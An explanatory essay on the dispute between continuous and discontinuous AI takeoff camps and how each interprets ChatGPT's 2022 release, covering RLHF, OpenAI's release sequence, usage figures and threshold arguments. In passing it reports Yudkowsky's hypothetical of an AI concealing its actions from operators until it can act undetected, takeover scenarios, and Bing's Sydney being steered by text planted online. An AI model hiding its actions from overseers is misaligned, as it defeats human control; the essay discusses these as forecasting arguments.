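# How the continuous and discontinuous takeoff camps read the arrival of ChatGPT

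## The takeoff dispute and the release of ChatGPT

The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes prose or computer code, on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it within five days. By then, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm, had argued for fourteen years over whether AI would reach and pass human ability gradually or in abrupt jumps. Both sides found support in ChatGPT's release, which could be read as evidence that AI advances in jumps or only that people notice its progress in jumps.

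Much practical planning depends on the wider dispute. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if progress is gradual, people will see that something enormous is under way before it becomes dangerous. Researchers can then experiment on systems slightly weaker than humans, and governments have time to act. If progress comes in a jump, the conventional view will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and the safety methods available then will have to work without trial and error.

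### Takeoff, speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The models of 2022 fell well short of skilled people at most tasks, so takeoff had not begun. ChatGPT is therefore only indirect evidence in the dispute, as one example of how AI progress reaches the world. Anyone who uses it to predict how takeoff will go has to assume that much stronger systems will arrive in a similar way.

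Writers have measured the length of takeoff in several ways. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists many of them, including that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the time from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

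Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, defined takeoff speed by economic growth. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 percent, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

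"Slow" is an odd word for a smooth takeoff. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, reports that Christiano compares it to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. If the original took about 150 years, this one would take 1.5 to 15 years. A smooth takeoff may even finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, according to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, because AI of middling ability speeds up AI research throughout, instead of contributing little until near the end.

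Continuity, which is separate from speed, concerns whether progress keeps to its earlier trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. It sizes a discontinuity by the years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Because the definition always refers to a stated measure, a single release can be a large discontinuity on one measure and none on another.

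A takeoff can therefore be continuous and fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away. Davidson's own forecast is both continuous and fast, with about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. A takeoff could also be slow and discontinuous, taking decades but including a few breakthroughs that were unpredictable from past trends.

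The names "continuous camp" and "discontinuous camp" separate the two questions better than "slow" and "fast" do. The continuous camp expects slightly weaker systems, with large effects of their own, to come before each powerful AI system. The discontinuous camp expects at least one abrupt jump in AI's capabilities or effects, with little warning from earlier systems. A member of the discontinuous camp can therefore accept that the technology improves smoothly and still expect its consequences to arrive all at once.

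### The disputants

The first landmark is a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008 (Haggstrom, 2013). Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that an AI better than people at designing AI would build an even better one, and that repeating this process might within weeks or even hours produce a system able to take over the world. The debaters called this "foom". Hanson thought that no single project would get so far ahead of everyone else.

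Hanson belongs with the continuous camp in doubting that a single AI system would run away from the rest, which was the point of disagreement with Yudkowsky, but otherwise fits that camp only loosely. Hanson did not expect growth to be slow. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* cites Hanson's argument that AI could make the economy double on a timescale of months. Hanson also sees history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the one before, and someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records, and MIRI later published the whole exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

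Christiano became the leading gradualist with his essay *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018. He argued that before anyone builds a thing, someone usually builds a slightly worse version of it, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world (Christiano, 2018). He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The second landmark came on 14 September 2021, when Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage in an online chat and then debated it with Christiano, its author. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky's main reply is that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology may have almost none of the impact. Yudkowsky also rejected economic growth as a measure of takeoff, expecting that it would most likely stay at ordinary rates until an AI abruptly killed everyone. The statistics would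 then never show the acceleration that Christiano wanted to time.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, agrees with Yudkowsky. In the discussion thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a colleague warned readers not to mistake MIRI's slowness to answer Christiano for agreement, and named Soares and Yudkowsky among those who still disagreed with him.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

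Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, from a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. It has learned from an enormous quantity of writing which words tend to follow which. When a person types in a request, the base model produces a plausible continuation, which may not be an answer. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might produce an explanation of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. A tuned version replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

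*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) points out that making a base model larger does not by itself make it answer requests instead of merely continuing text. The remedy is further training, called instruction tuning. In its simplest form, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate those answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a model using human ratings of its outputs. It usually starts from a model that has already learned by imitation. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Developers use many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more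 likely.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) hired trainers to write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with its older data from single requests, had trainers rank alternative replies, and repeated the reward step several times.

RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters prefer, which may not be correct. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that this stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against, and that trainers' preference for long, thorough-looking replies had made the model wordy. The fact that people prefer a model's answers after tuning is therefore weak evidence that it knows more or reasons better than it did before.

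### The sequence of releases

GPT-3, released in 2020, was new mainly in its size. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, roughly a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI offered it to developers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune magazine, reported that the company soon found that getting GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted could be tricky.

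InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with instruction tuning and human feedback, followed in January 2022 and became the default model on the API. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, while scores on academic language tests held up. OpenAI said in the same announcement that these models had already been in beta on the API for more than a year, so some developers had access to a model tuned to follow instructions nearly two years before ChatGPT.

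The underlying model changed in March 2022 with text-davinci-002, an early member of the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained on a blend of text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model outputs that raters had given top marks, and did not use RLHF. Hardly anyone outside the company knew that the model was no longer GPT-3. The name GPT-3.5 became public only around the launch of ChatGPT, and AIwire (2022) remarked that week that OpenAI had not previously announced the update. The public record for 2022 therefore does not mark the point where the base model improved.

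OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. The new element was RLHF. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, the model wrote longer texts and handled more complex instructions than text-davinci-002, at the same price. Leike said that it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, and that the tuning had taken very little computing power and data compared with the original training. Leike worked for OpenAI, which had good reason to promote the release, so a remark that plays it down is more credible.

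OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which it described as a tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. It said the tuning used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. ChatGPT could handle follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. It was also newly accessible, since anyone could open an account and talk to it in plain language for free during what OpenAI called a research preview.

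OpenAI had nearly dropped the project. Kahn reports that work on it began in early 2022 and that the first testers were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned for a while to specialist chatbots for professionals, ran short of suitable data, and only then released the general one to the public. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, admitted he had doubted it would work.

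On 1 March 2023 OpenAI made the chat model available to developers through its API as gpt-3.5-turbo. It cost one tenth as much as text-davinci-003, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. Other companies could now build the technology behind ChatGPT into their own products cheaply.

GPT-4, the next full generation and a more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. Kahn had reported in January that it was already in testing, so it cannot have been a response to the excitement over ChatGPT. Its timing did affect how fast progress seemed. Developers who had used GPT-3 since 2020 waited almost three years for GPT-4 and saw several intermediate models, while people whose first language model was ChatGPT saw GPT-4 arrive fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release.

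### The first users

The figure of one million users in five days comes from OpenAI, and Thompson (2022), an AI consultant, traces it in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* to a Twitter post by Brockman. According to Kahn, Facebook needed ten months to reach the same number. GPT-3 may be a better comparison because it was an earlier OpenAI model. Thompson says it had one million subscribed users within two years of its release. However, ChatGPT was much easier for newcomers to start using, since it was a free web page and GPT-3 was a product for developers.

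Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the better-known figure, 100 million users within two months, from web-traffic data. It refers to people active in a given month, whereas OpenAI's million counted everyone who had tried the service since launch, so the two numbers do not form a single growth curve. Thompson's figure of 1.6 billion for March 2023 counts visits, and one person can visit many times. These figures are imprecise, but even if they were off by a factor of two or three, ChatGPT's early growth would still be far ahead of GPT-3's. That growth also exceeded OpenAI's expectations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

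## The continuous reading, in which perception jumped and capability did not

Christiano gave the continuous camp its best-known reading of ChatGPT in January 2023, within two months of the release. He held that people had underestimated language models for years and that ChatGPT made many of them notice at once, while the underlying technology kept improving at roughly its usual pace. His reading builds on a general argument about technology he had published five years earlier.

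### Why usefulness should rise without large gaps

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly capable one because it is easier to build, and that it would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much. The world would then already be changing fast when the most powerful systems arrived. His criterion of a four-year doubling in output is meant to capture this. He thought the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

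Human evolution looks like another exception. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans are enormously better at making technology. If evolution had been selecting for technological skill, this would suggest that tripling a mind's computing power, with a little adjustment, can take it from nearly useless to dominating the planet. Christiano answered that evolution was selecting for other things, and that the ability of human groups to do science was almost a fluke. A trait can change abruptly if earlier versions were not optimized for it. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so they would make the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee as useful as they could, and he expected the result to look nothing like a real chimpanzee.

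The argument allows some properties of AI to improve unevenly, because any design trades one quality against another, such as breadth against speed or cost. If general reasoning turns out to be very valuable, developers will accept slow and expensive systems to have some of it early. The best combination available at a given time still improves gradually, and Christiano agreed when a reader summed up his position this way.

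Christiano argued that investors would also have reason to fund intermediate systems. If a company could raise some amount of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier another company could almost certainly have justified raising half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, because it would have collected six months of enormous profits. He reasoned similarly about deployment time. Current systems take a long time to deploy and very powerful ones would take little, so the systems in between should take an intermediate amount of time.

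That last claim does not fit ChatGPT well. GPT-3 took up to two years to gain a million users, ChatGPT took five days, and no OpenAI language model in between took a few months. However, Christiano had in mind businesses putting systems to work, which is very different from people signing up for a website.

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied the argument to a single product. The underlying model becomes more useful with each year of research, but whether the public sees a jump depends on when somebody first builds the product. If developers build it early, it starts as a weak demonstration and gradually comes to matter, but if they wait until the technology is good, it has a large effect as soon as it arrives. Christiano thought developers tended to build somewhat early. His example was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which he considered a radically better demonstration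 than anything before it but still not useful.

Christiano also said in that debate that progress is easier where people have spent little money. He expected spending on AI to grow so large, perhaps to trillions of dollars, that few easy gains would remain by the time AI could transform the world. This matters for ChatGPT because if developers had been trying as hard as they could to make AI useful in 2022, someone should have released a good language model in a free chat window well before OpenAI did. A defender of Christiano can say that the market was still small and neglected, and that developers will not miss such opportunities once competition is heavy. That defence is reasonable, but it makes ChatGPT a poor guide to takeoff for both camps.

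### Christiano's account of ChatGPT

Christiano gave his reading in an online discussion of his work on RLHF, which he had helped develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Critics in the safety field blamed that work for ChatGPT's success and for the rush of investment that followed. He replied that ChatGPT had its impact because of a "big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality". He wrote that this gap was going to close sooner or later, and that if ChatGPT had not closed it, the release of GPT-4 probably would have.

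Christiano noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, whereas it had designed earlier models for developers to build on. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT in a way that let far more people try it. He said people had not appreciated how good GPT-3 was or how much models had improved since, and that the conversational training and easy access made their discovery of this go viral. He expected any large differences in capability to come mostly from improvements unrelated to RLHF.

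In the same exchange, he said that capability had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. His reading is consistent with a great deal of progress over the two years between those models, as long as it did not all come in the last week of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

Christiano pointed to Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. He wrote that it had trained an extremely similar conversational agent long before ChatGPT and had used it for research without generating any buzz. If the two systems were as alike as he said, the ability had existed for some time with no public effect, and OpenAI added public access. He gave no measurements of the similarity.

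Christiano had a personal interest in the view that RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success, because it would mean he had not done much to speed up AI. But he had held the gradualist view for years before anyone accused him of speeding up AI, and people with other interests described the release in similar terms.

Sam Altman was one of them. Asked in January 2023 why ChatGPT had caught on, he said he did not really know, but that OpenAI had offered the model for ChatGPT in its API for "10 months or something" before making the chatbot. He had thought somebody else would build it. He believed people wanted to interact with these models through dialogue, and he thought the necessary pieces had existed for a while.

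The dates only roughly support Altman's claim. Developers had been able to use a GPT-3.5 model for about eight months when ChatGPT came out, but they did not get the version tuned for chat until after the launch. He must therefore have meant a model built on much the same base as ChatGPT but tuned differently.

OpenAI's researchers gave the same account. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history of the project, Jan Leike says the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, says the company "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". But the oral history also says the conversational training data had a big effect, which supports Christiano's decision to include it on his list.

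### A toy model of access

An example with invented numbers shows how use of a language model can jump while its ability grows steadily. Suppose the model has an ability of 20 points in 2020 and gains 10 points every year. People differ in how much use they have for it, so give each person a number *w*, spread evenly over the population between 0 and 1, and let the model's value to that person be *w* times its ability. A person uses the model only if this value exceeds the effort of getting access, which is 36 points through a developers' interface and 12 points through a free chat window.

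If ability is *A* and effort is *c*, the users are the people for whom *w* is greater than *c*/*A*. Their share of the population is 1 − *c*/*A*, or zero if *c* is greater than *A*.

| Year | Ability (invented) | Share using it through the developers' interface | Share using it through a chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 0% | 40% |
| 2021 | 30 | 0% | 60% |
| 2022 | 40 | 10% | 70% |
| 2023 | 50 | 28% | 76% |

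Now suppose that the company offers only the developers' interface until the end of 2022 and then opens the chat window. Use rises from 10 to 70 percent of the population while ability stays at 40, so someone counting users sees a sevenfold jump that a measure of ability would not show.

So far the example has assumed that everybody knows how good the language model is. To add the perception gap, suppose that people who have not tried it still believe its ability is 20, as it was in 2020. Nobody will now use the developers' interface, because it takes 36 points of effort and even the keenest person expects only 20 points of value. The chat window draws in 40 percent of the population while they still hold the outdated belief. These people find that the model is twice as good as they thought and tell everyone else, which raises the share to 70 percent. Correcting the belief without opening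 the chat window would have brought in only 10 percent. Easy access and the correction of beliefs therefore reinforce each other, much as Christiano described.

The numbers are also a reason to doubt his claim that GPT-4 would probably have closed the gap anyway. In the model, the better system of 2023 attracts only 28 percent of people through the developers' interface, even if everybody judges it correctly. GPT-4's greater ability alone would therefore not have closed the gap, because people would also have needed an easier way to use it. A competitor or a start-up might have provided one, and would have had more reason to try with a stronger system to sell.

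A leap in ability could also have produced ChatGPT's user growth, so that growth doesn't distinguish between the two readings. If ability had tripled from 40 to 120 while the model was available only through the developers' interface, 70 percent of the population would have used it without a chat window. Telling the readings apart requires looking at what OpenAI changed between its earlier models and ChatGPT, and a determined opponent disagreed with Christiano about those changes.

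### Whether human feedback made the difference

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, told Christiano that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF". He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and he took ChatGPT as confirmation. He guessed that ChatGPT's release brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF.

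If Habryka was right, the perception gap explains much less than Christiano thought. A cheap round of further training would have turned a model that was hard to sell into a product with 100 million users. That would be a small technical step with a very large effect, as the discontinuous camp expects.

Habryka overstated the facts, however. He guessed that OpenAI had made no major updates to GPT-3 before ChatGPT, and Christiano corrected him. ChatGPT had a newer base model than GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it on conversations. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had said so little about GPT-3.5, and it is a small example of the perception gap in someone who followed AI closely.

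Christiano preferred to compare text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned by imitation, with text-davinci-003, which it had tuned with RLHF. In side-by-side tests he had seen on similar tasks, RLHF had a real but modest advantage. He concluded that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

Habryka did not believe this, and said it was probably the crux. He argued that good example dialogues are laborious to produce and give a company less control over what a chatbot will say. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies could not keep them from making controversial statements. Christiano thought it was the underlying models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

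OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which had RLHF but no free chat window, two days before ChatGPT. If it had been OpenAI's newest product for several months, its reception would have shown how much excitement RLHF could create without easy access.

One other participant in the discussion had generated dialogues with text-davinci-002 and run several small Turing tests, in which a person tries to tell a machine's replies from a human's. This participant found the results unimpressive, and ChatGPT seemed qualitatively better on the day it came out. Another had spent the previous month experimenting with GPT-3 and found its interface about as convenient as ChatGPT's, but noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer.

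Easier access cannot explain what these two people noticed, because they already had access. Two users are a tiny sample, but their reports count against any version of the continuous reading that relies on the chat interface alone. The reports do not show that RLHF caused the improvement. Conversational training, which is on Christiano's list, could have caused it, as could a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). One participant cited an experiment suggesting that ChatGPT's context window held 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

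Habryka found what he considered better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and Habryka took it to show what the next best method could achieve. He called the result "economically unviable". Users of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation, had been playing with ChatGPT for longer, with much less disastrous results.

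Sydney and ChatGPT differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of RLHF. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Sydney could also search the web, and some users deliberately put text online for it to find. The original ChatGPT could not be attacked this way. One participant thought that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, whereas text-davinci-002 and Google's conversational model LaMDA did not, although neither had been through RLHF. Habryka admitted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney without RLHF, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

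Even so, the case exposed a weakness in Christiano's evidence. As Gwern pointed out, average scores on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave. Another participant suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well they can do the latter. RLHF could therefore have only the modest advantage Christiano had seen in side-by-side tests and still make a large difference to whether a company is willing to release its model to the public.

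This makes it harder to treat training and access as separate causes. In the toy model, the company could open the chat window freely. OpenAI could open a real one only if it considered the model fit for millions of strangers to use, and RLHF probably helped persuade it. Christiano has good grounds for saying that RLHF added little to what the model could do, but Habryka has the better case on what made a public release possible. If both are right, a change in training helped bring the model's existing abilities to the public, and the underlying capability still did not jump.

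Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about technological change in general. Christiano said that he tended to give more weight to fundamentals, and that Habryka saw events as more random and contingent. They disagreed less in practice than the tone of their argument suggests, since both ended up estimating that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by a matter of weeks.

### What OpenAI had allowed developers to build

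In his remark about the API, Altman also said that OpenAI kept encouraging outside developers to build a product around dialogue, but "people wouldn't quite do it". OpenAI's own rules may partly explain this, because for a long time they prohibited most of the chatbots that those developers might have built. The fact that hundreds of firms had the model is therefore weaker evidence that even professionals failed to see what it was good for.

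OpenAI's developer forum preserves some of the arguments over these rules. In *Safety guidance*, the developer of a chatbot called Raven asked about its possible use by children. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said that open-ended chatbots were currently "a disallowed use case". When another user asked whether the ban was total, the developer quoted OpenAI's documentation, which described a very high bar for approval. OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots if their makers could reliably keep them to particular topics. A chatbot that would discuss anything, as ChatGPT later did, was unlikely to be approved.

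OpenAI had reasons for its caution. The answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, another page on the forum, is a flat no, because people might become attached to an open-ended chatbot, misuse it, or rely on it for medical or legal advice. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed the rules halfway through a project and no longer permitted the application. The reply explained that OpenAI limited chatbots to a clear business or user-value purpose to reduce risks such as false information and incitement to violence. Another developer in that thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 without content filters. It gave good advice about places to visit in Hawaii and then maintained that using racist words was not racist.

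That experience supports Habryka's side of the earlier argument. GPT-3 could already hold a useful conversation, but its worst answers made it unfit for the public.

OpenAI enforced the rules. Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, had used GPT-3 to build a chatbot named Samantha and let other people customise it through a site called Project December. One man customised it to imitate his dead fiancée. In September 2021, Futurism reported that OpenAI had told Rohrer to restrict the project or shut it down, and then withdrawn his access.

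OpenAI loosened the restrictions only shortly before it released ChatGPT. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval of their applications, provided that they followed the company's policies. On 9 November OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register applications. So for about nine of Altman's ten months, anyone who wanted to launch a general chatbot on OpenAI's models needed the company's permission. Developers then had five weeks to launch one without waiting for approval before OpenAI released its own free chatbot.

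None of this changes the part of Altman's remark that matters most to the continuous camp, that a model much like ChatGPT's was on the API for most of 2022. The inference that nobody built a chatbot because nobody saw the point is weaker, because Rohrer saw it in 2020 and attracted users until OpenAI stopped him. In the toy model, a prohibition raises the effort of access above any possible value, so use stays near zero however well people understand the technology.

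Better evidence of misperception comes from inside OpenAI. The company did not need anyone's approval and knew its models better than any outsider, yet it had nearly dropped the general chatbot. Christiano's account predicts this kind of underestimate, and OpenAI's rules for developers cannot explain it.

The rules bring the episode close to an exception that Christiano had allowed for. In the 2021 debate he said that a hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt one, was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. Something similar happened on a small scale with chatbots built on OpenAI's models. The company permitted few of them while the models improved, and once it opened access, the accumulated improvements took effect within days. Christiano made a related point when he defended RLHF,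 arguing that holding back such methods would create an overhang. His forecast of gradual change thus depends on people being free and willing to use each new system as it becomes available.

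## The discontinuous reading, in which a small step released a large effect

The discontinuous camp has no reading of ChatGPT as well known as Christiano's. Readers have to piece one together from an argument Yudkowsky made fourteen months before the release and from what he and Soares wrote about language models in 2025. Yudkowsky argued that a technology can improve smoothly while its effects arrive abruptly, because the effects depend on crossing some critical level. ChatGPT would then be a modest improvement on earlier models that happened to cross such a level.

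### Why a near-complete precursor may have little effect

In his September 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would usually come before an incredibly capable one. However abrupt the takeoff, he wrote, somebody could look back and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. Some step in the process is always continuous on some measure, but the world can still change abruptly. He objected to Christiano's inference that the earlier systems would have had almost as much effect. In the transcript of his discussion with Christiano, he complained that the essay keeps appealing to one invalid intuition, that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact.

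AI systems built from similar technology can differ greatly in ability. A system may contain 19 of the 20 ideas its successor needs and still have far less than 95 percent of its successor's ability. Much of what any two AI systems share is routine, such as multiplying large tables of numbers on specialised chips, so the number of shared parts is a poor predictor of how well either one performs.

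A small gain in ability can also produce a large change in effect. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, whereas a slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would be free to act. In his more ordinary examples, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps when trials and approvals take up the rest of the time, and an AI that drives well puts no cars on the road if regulators forbid it. Ability can therefore improve for years with little effect until it removes the bottleneck.

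His example from the field at the time was GPT-3. He granted that people might one day call it a forerunner of something much greater, but said it was not transforming society because it was "not over the social-transformation threshold". He did not say how to measure that threshold. He seems to have had in mind something like an AI that could get around bureaucratic obstacles, which ChatGPT plainly could not do. Applying his argument to ChatGPT requires a much lower threshold, perhaps the point at which an ordinary person finds a language model worth using.

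Another of his remarks fits the episode better without any adjustment. He wrote that a slightly worse AI may well exist but turn out to be irrelevant, because it was not the one whose exciting results persuaded a company's board to go all in on a bigger version. A GPT-3.5 model was available to developers for about eight months before ChatGPT, but investors and rival companies largely ignored it until ChatGPT came out and they responded to that.

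Yudkowsky also argued that public reactions can be discontinuous, using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Such an event isn't necessarily preceded, a year earlier, by a news story one tenth as large. Even if a smaller attack had come first, he argued, the world's response would have jumped between the two. Christiano would call this a jump in perception, and he and Yudkowsky could agree that one occurred with ChatGPT. They would disagree about its value as evidence. For Christiano, it shows that the public was badly informed about a steady trend. Yudkowsky counts the response as part of what happens in the world, and people planning for AI have to cope with sudden responses as well as sudden inventions.

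### What the historical examples support

Yudkowsky relies most on the example of chimpanzees and humans. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. Christiano had answered that evolution was not selecting for technological skill. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still reached humans by adding fairly few genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change brings a far wider range of abilities, whatever the designer is aiming for, and that AI developers could come across one too.

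He conceded part of Christiano's point, that developers who aim at generality should expect a somewhat different path from evolution's, and that GPT-3 already had a broad, shallow competence unlike that of any animal. The human example shows that such a step is possible, but not that AI developers will reach it before shallower systems have changed the economy. The human case was also slow by planners' standards, since people lived as foragers for most of the history of the species. Yudkowsky answers that even ten thousand years is very short in evolutionary time, and that AI development moves much faster than evolution.

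The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 shows a jump in ability. They built prototypes, but none was a powered aeroplane that flew 80 percent slower. In a later transcribed discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an ordinary industry as it improved. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. The Flyer was a jump in ability whose effects took decades, so it is a poor match for ChatGPT, which had effects within weeks and may hardly have jumped in ability at all.

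Bitcoin supports Yudkowsky's claim about precursors. He knew of no cryptocurrency from a year earlier that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. But Bitcoin had few users for some time after its launch in 2009, and a person watching its transactions would have had years of notice before it mattered to banks or governments. The case therefore shows that nearly complete precursors can fail, but not that the first success takes the world by surprise.

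AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is technologically the closest of the four to ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said that it contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go performance. This supports the view that a small technical step can produce a large jump in ability. But AlphaGo had little direct effect outside Go, and breaking a trend is easier on a single well-defined task than across everything people do.

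Of the examples so far, only the chimpanzee one goes from a small change in design to an enormous change in the world. Nuclear weapons are a second such case, and Christiano himself had named them as the biggest exception to gradual progress. A table in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* rates the first atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, Gutenberg's printing press and the growth of the petroleum industry from about 1850 as big discontinuities, and gives photography a "probably not". If these ratings are right, big jumps are less exceptional than Christiano supposed. But the table uses the word "discontinuity" loosely, since the oil industry took decades to grow and anyone could watch it happen.

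The entry on printing is the most relevant to ChatGPT. It attributes the jump partly to an overhang, meaning resources that already exist but have not yet taken effect. Printers had already worked with Chinese characters, which are harder to print than the Latin alphabet, so much of the technology was ready when somebody applied it to the alphabet. Both camps can describe ChatGPT similarly, as a small last step that put years of earlier work to use.

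### Threshold effects and the nuclear example

A threshold effect is a large change in outcome caused by a small change in a quantity that crosses a critical level. Yudkowsky's example in 2021 was a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. After *n* generations, a population of *N* neutrons becomes *N* × *k*ⁿ.

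Yudkowsky compared a factor of 0.999 with a factor of 1.001. The two differ by about a fifth of one percent, and the formula gives these results:

| Generations | Population at *k* = 0.999 | Population at *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% of the original | 2.7 times the original |
| 5,000 | 0.7% of the original | 148 times the original |
| 10,000 | 0.005% of the original | about 22,000 times the original |

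After 5,000 generations the second population is about 22,000 times as large as the first. The same physics applies below and above a factor of one. Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they point out that a little more uranium is enough to cause a runaway reaction, even if the neutrons hit the atoms no harder than before.

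Yudkowsky used the example in response to Christiano's claim that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He accepted that order, but thought Christiano's readers would naturally imagine five years between the two when the argument didn't rule out five days. Progress peters out if each improvement to an AI leads to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, but accelerates if it leads to slightly more.

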